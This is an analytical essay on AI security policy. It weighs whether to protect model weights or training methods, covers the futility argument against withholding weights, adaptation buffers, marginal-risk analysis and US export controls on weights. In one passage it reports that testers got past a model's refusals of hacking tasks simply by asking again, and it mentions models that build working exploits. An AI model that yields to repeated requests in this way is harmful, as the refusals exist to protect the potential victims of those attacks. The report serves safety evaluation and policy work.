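Methods and plans have leaked from leading companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential material about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. In March, a wrong default setting left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents open to the public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic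 leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). Draft announcements among them described Mythos as far ahead of any other model at attacking software, so rivals learned that this capability was achievable before Anthropic meant to tell them.

These cases fit RAND's view that weights are easier to contain, though there are too few to prove it. The largest outflow of methods is legal and happens when employees change jobs. California, where most of the leading American companies are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Employees who leave aren't allowed to take documents, but they still remember which approaches worked.

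### Which secret to protect first

RAND's earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on weights because they result from all of a developer's spending on compute, data and research, and a thief can get them for a tiny fraction of that cost. This argument is strongest when the current model is already worth stealing, and it doesn't depend on any particular forecast about future models. The report still urged companies to start early because the strongest protections would take years to develop.

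In *Situational Awareness*, an essay published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that protecting training methods was more urgent than protecting weights. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. The weights of 2024 would be out of date by then, but companies were already inventing the methods they would use to train those systems. He warned that the companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and that this could help China as much as ten times more computing power. In the formula above, k = 10 would save 90 per cent of the cost of every model. He also thought protecting weights would become critical once a stolen model could do AI research, and he wanted companies to start preparing for that immediately.

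His argument assumes that China could not find the methods without stealing them. Reasoning models are the best test of this assumption so far, and they count against it, since DeepSeek published R1 only seven months after his essay. There is no public evidence that stolen information helped, though it may have. Smaller, unpublished know-how may stay secret longer, which would help to explain Meta's trouble with Llama 4.

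Brundage took the opposite view in early 2025. He thinks companies can protect the weights of their most capable models and should learn to do it cheaply, but that protecting a large share of their methods is impractical. By his estimate, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a security measure that halved the speed of its research. He expects that it will still matter who has the best weights, because methods are only useful with chips, most chips are used to run finished models, and governments can control chips to some extent.

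He seems right to put weights first, because secret methods can't protect a model whose weights are easy to steal, and guarding the weight file inconveniences far fewer people than keeping methods secret. But a state-backed laboratory that already has models near the frontier would gain little new ability from a weight file, while a method it lacked could improve every model it trained afterwards. Aschenbrenner's concern about methods is still reasonable when the adversary is a laboratory of that kind.

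Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't say which secrets deserve protection, but they mention that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth security level for its weights and the second for its methods if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. Brundage recommends something close to this. These levels would protect the weights from most attackers, but a foreign intelligence service could still learn a good deal about the methods by recruiting one well-placed researcher.

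## Whether withholding weights is worth it: the arguments premise by premise

Guarding a weight file costs money and slows down the people who work with it. Withholding also keeps a model from people who would have put it to good use. Critics doubt that it gains enough to justify this, because they expect somebody else to publish a similar model before long. Their case, the futility argument, goes like this:

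1. Somebody else will produce an equivalent model.
2. Somebody who has one will publish its weights.
3. This will happen soon.
4. The time until then is worth little.
5. So withholding the weights achieves little.

### Whether somebody will produce an equivalent

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, agree with Horowitz and Kahn that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium. The core techniques are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. The cases so far mostly support them. GPT-3 had a rival seven months after its paper appeared, and Claude Mythos Preview had one within weeks.

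The American government was more hopeful in January 2025. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, explained that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of advanced chips, and concluded that controls on chips and weights could together regulate who gets such models. Chip controls probably do reduce the number of developers who can match a leading model, but the premise is true if even one developer can.

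The premise that others will soon reproduce a capability is less safe for unusual abilities. Many developers are trying to improve their models at programming, so several will reach any given level. Other developers might take years to reproduce an ability that depends on rare laboratory data.

### Whether anyone will publish it

A developer that matches a withheld model may also withhold its own, as the developers of the first nine models comparable to GPT-3 did.

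The chance that somebody publishes grows quickly with the number of developers. If n developers have an equivalent model and each publishes with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one publishes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 20 per cent chance of releasing weights with a given capability, the chance that at least one will is 67 per cent with five developers and 89 per cent with ten. Nick Bostrom and his co-authors call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. The developer most willing to release decides for everyone, even if the others have good reasons to hold back.

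Real decisions about releasing weights are not independent, however. Most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, and a single order from Beijing could stop all of those companies from publishing weights. An American ban would have less effect. Lambert argued on Interconnects that another country would then build the best open models and become the centre of the technology. That is a good objection to a national ban, but it doesn't settle whether one company should publish one dangerous model.

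The measured lags for closed models on sale mostly fall between two and ten months, and Kapoor and Narayanan give a figure of a few months at most. That is a short time for a government drafting a law but a long time for a company that only has to install an update.

### The case for withholding

People who favour withholding argue from different premises:

1. Nobody can undo the release of a weight file.
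2. Most people who would misuse a model can't pay to train an equivalent.
3. Defenders can use the time before somebody publishes one.
4. So withholding the weights buys something real.

Supporters of open models accept that release is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes many benefits of openness and still states that "open release of model weights is irreversible". AISI adds that the developer can no longer improve the safeguards once people have the weights. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

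A company can publish a withheld model later but can't undo a release, so a company unsure of the danger keeps both options open by waiting. But waiting delays the benefits of release. AISI notes that some safety research needs the weights and that users of an open model can keep their data private. The permanence of a release also matters less when the capability is already public. For example, another model as good as GLM-5.3 at building browser exploits would add little to what attackers can already download.

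Most would-be misusers can't pay for training, but they no longer need to once a richer developer publishes an equivalent model. Both sides can therefore agree on most of the facts and still disagree about how valuable a delay of a few months is.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the interval an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and adding safeguards.

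She objects that a given AI capability keeps getting cheaper to build. A government can track the most advanced models because they remain expensive to train, but to stop anyone from getting a model's help with a pathogen, it has to police more people every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged governments to work on reducing the harm from whatever does spread.

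Toner nevertheless supports short delays. She values the current practice in which developers keep the most advanced models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. She also wants better forecasts, because the buffer starts when people can clearly see an ability coming:

buffer = T(open equivalent) − T(clear forecast)

Suppose tests in January show that an ability is close, a company builds and withholds the model in April, and an open equivalent appears in September. The protected period is five months, counted from April, but the buffer is eight, counted from January. NTIA, the American government's adviser on telecommunications policy, considers closed models good indicators of what open ones will later be able to do, so testing them is one way to get this kind of early warning. Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already started when she wrote,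 and suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

The value of the time depends on how long preparation takes. Suppose defenders need R months to protect themselves, and withholding keeps the ability from attackers for P months. If the defenders start at once, then

months of exposure = max(0, R − P)

If repairs take 12 months (R) and defenders get a 5-month head start (P), they are exposed for seven months instead of twelve. If they do nothing until the release, they are still exposed for twelve months, starting later. Horowitz and Kahn make the same point about export controls in AI Frontiers, arguing that controls provide time and the policy question is how to use it. The record for Mythos Preview was mixed, since large companies made many repairs but most of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers stayed unfixed.

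Release might also make defenders faster. If everyone could run the model from the first day, volunteers who maintain small programs could check their own code. If that cut R from twelve months to five, immediate release would leave systems exposed for five months, less time than withholding would. Lambert makes a related argument that nobody should have to rely on one private company to judge the security of essential infrastructure.

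This objection is serious, but two things weaken it. A company with adequate safeguards can sell access to a model without releasing its weights, which gives defenders much of the benefit. Also, the slow step in 2026 was people writing and checking repairs, and wider access to a model that finds flaws would have sped that up only partly.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She doesn't claim that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

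Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions than Toner, but they say that limiting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders more time. Their main worry is that governments will rely on secrecy alone, and that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could then end the protection before anyone had prepared. They say governments might rely on secrecy because restrictions need only an order from the executive, while preparation needs money from the legislature and cooperation among many agencies.

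The weakest premise of the futility argument is that the interval before others reproduce the capability has little value. Well-known critics of long-term controls don't defend this premise, though it holds in practice when nobody uses the time.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to judge a particular release. They ask about its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. An analyst should

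1. identify the threat and who would carry it out,
2. estimate how much of that risk exists without open models,
3. describe the existing defences,
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk,
5. consider how easily new defences could deal with the addition, and
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviews seven earlier studies of misuse and finds the analysis incomplete in six. It then works through two examples. It judges the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models can run on a phone and users can easily get around their safeguards.

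How much harm a new open model adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose criminals carry out 60 successful attacks a month without AI and 100 with the best open model, and a new one would raise this to 120. The new model adds 60 attacks a month compared with a world without AI, but only 20 compared with what people can already download. For a company deciding whether to publish, the relevant comparison is with what will happen if it doesn't. Publishing now adds 20 × 5 = 100 attacks if somebody else will publish an equivalent in five months, and none if an equivalent is already out.

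This way of counting can miss a large combined increase when many developers use it. If five companies in a row each released a model that added 20 attacks a month, the total would double from 100 to 200. Each company would be right about its own release, but a government would still have reason to worry about the total.

Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement on software flaws is also out of date. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By the autumn of 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.3, which builds working browser exploits.

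In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that for years automatic tools have been better than people at finding flaws. Anyone could get those tools, and they became a core part of defenders' work. This is a fair answer about finding flaws, but it is less convincing about building exploits, the ability that set Mythos Preview apart. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that schools, hospitals and power grids face a real risk.

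Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risk and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Such dangers matter most for the first open model with a new ability, since later models can be judged partly by what happened after the first was released.

### Three thought experiments

If every laboratory published its full recipes but withheld its weights, other leading laboratories could match a new model after one training run. For a model like Grok 4, that run takes between three months and a little over a year on 100,000 H100s. A group with $4.9 million, a hundredth of the run's cost, would still have to wait between one and four years. Open recipes might shorten that wait, because groups could improve on one another's methods.

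Suppose every laboratory publishes its weights and hides its recipes. Anyone who can rent about twenty chips has the capability on the day of release, so the protected period is zero for almost everybody. The secret recipes only partly protect the ability to make the next model, because the weights and the model's outputs reveal some of the method. Small groups never learn how to build anything comparable. They don't need to while the releases continue, but if the laboratories stopped, these groups would be left with ageing models that they could only adjust.

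Finally, suppose that all laboratories but one withhold their weights and recipes, and that the exception publishes both when it catches up, eight months after the leaders. The other laboratories' secrecy then keeps the capability from outsiders for only eight months, although hiding their recipes may be part of the reason the exception is so far behind. If the exception were level with the leaders, their secrecy would not delay outsiders at all.

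| Who gains the capability, and when | Rival leading laboratory | Group with $4.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| All publish recipes and withhold weights | After one training run | After one to four years |
| All publish weights and hide recipes | On the day of release | On the day of release |
| One laboratory, eight months behind, publishes both | Within eight months | After eight months |

The last case also shows that the effect of one developer's restraint depends on how soon another would publish. If the only remaining publisher stops, the wait for small groups goes from eight months to years. If there are two publishers, eight and nine months behind, and the faster one stops, the wait grows by one month. With many publishers, each can correctly say that its own restraint would add almost nothing to the wait.

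### An export rule with a moving threshold

The Bureau's January 2025 rule took account of published equivalents. It required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, with exceptions for companies from the United States and eighteen partners. The Bureau reasoned that outsiders can often read about or reverse-engineer a model's architecture and code more easily than they can train new weights.

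Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the control started at 10²⁶ training operations and excluded all published weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it also excluded closed models less powerful than the most advanced open one, even above 10²⁶. If C is a model's training compute and C(open) is that of the most advanced published model, the rule covered a closed model when

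C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ C(open)

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the control's threshold as rising when more advanced models are published. Suppose a company had a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The company would need a licence until somebody published a more advanced model trained with, say, 3 × 10²⁶. Its model would then be exempt, while a closed model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ would still be covered.

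Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that the Bureau used training compute as a stand-in for performance. Compute is a poor stand-in when open developers train efficiently. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI found only five months behind closed models on short hacking tasks, took about 10²⁵ operations in its main stage of training, a tenth of the rule's starting threshold. Its publication would not have moved the threshold, so the rule could have continued to control the weights of closed models that were no better at hacking than models anyone could download.

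*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions. A developer could escape it by publishing, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule did not inhibit publication "in any way". The criticism is right about open release, which the rule could not delay, but the rule would have made theft harder. One security condition, in the copy of the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required data-centre operators to use a narrow, reviewed interface for any connection through which the weights could leave in six months or less. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, that means any connection faster than about 0.8 megabits a second.

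Companies never had to comply in practice, although the deadline was 15 May 2025. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told his officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau also listed a plan to rescind it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). After a decision by Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the rule was still legally in effect, because the department had announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule but had taken no valid legal step to release companies from it.

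Some later measures concern chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing exports of certain chips to China case by case. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the government submitted a draft rule on AI hardware for review in late February and withdrew it at an early stage.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the 2025 rule. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the department claimed authority over an AI model as an item under export law and treated giving someone access to the model as an export. The law firm calls both claims novel. The 2025 rule restricted the weights file but let data-centre operators keep selling access to models, so it did nothing about distillation. A control on access could slow distillation, but it would also shut out ordinary foreign customers.

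Two months later the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which it doesn't plan to publish. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, a leaked detail suggests that the framework leaves out open-weight models, perhaps because the administration wants more American ones. If the leak is accurate, the framework offers American developers a review before they sell access to a closed model, which they could later withdraw, but not before they publish weights, which they can never recall.
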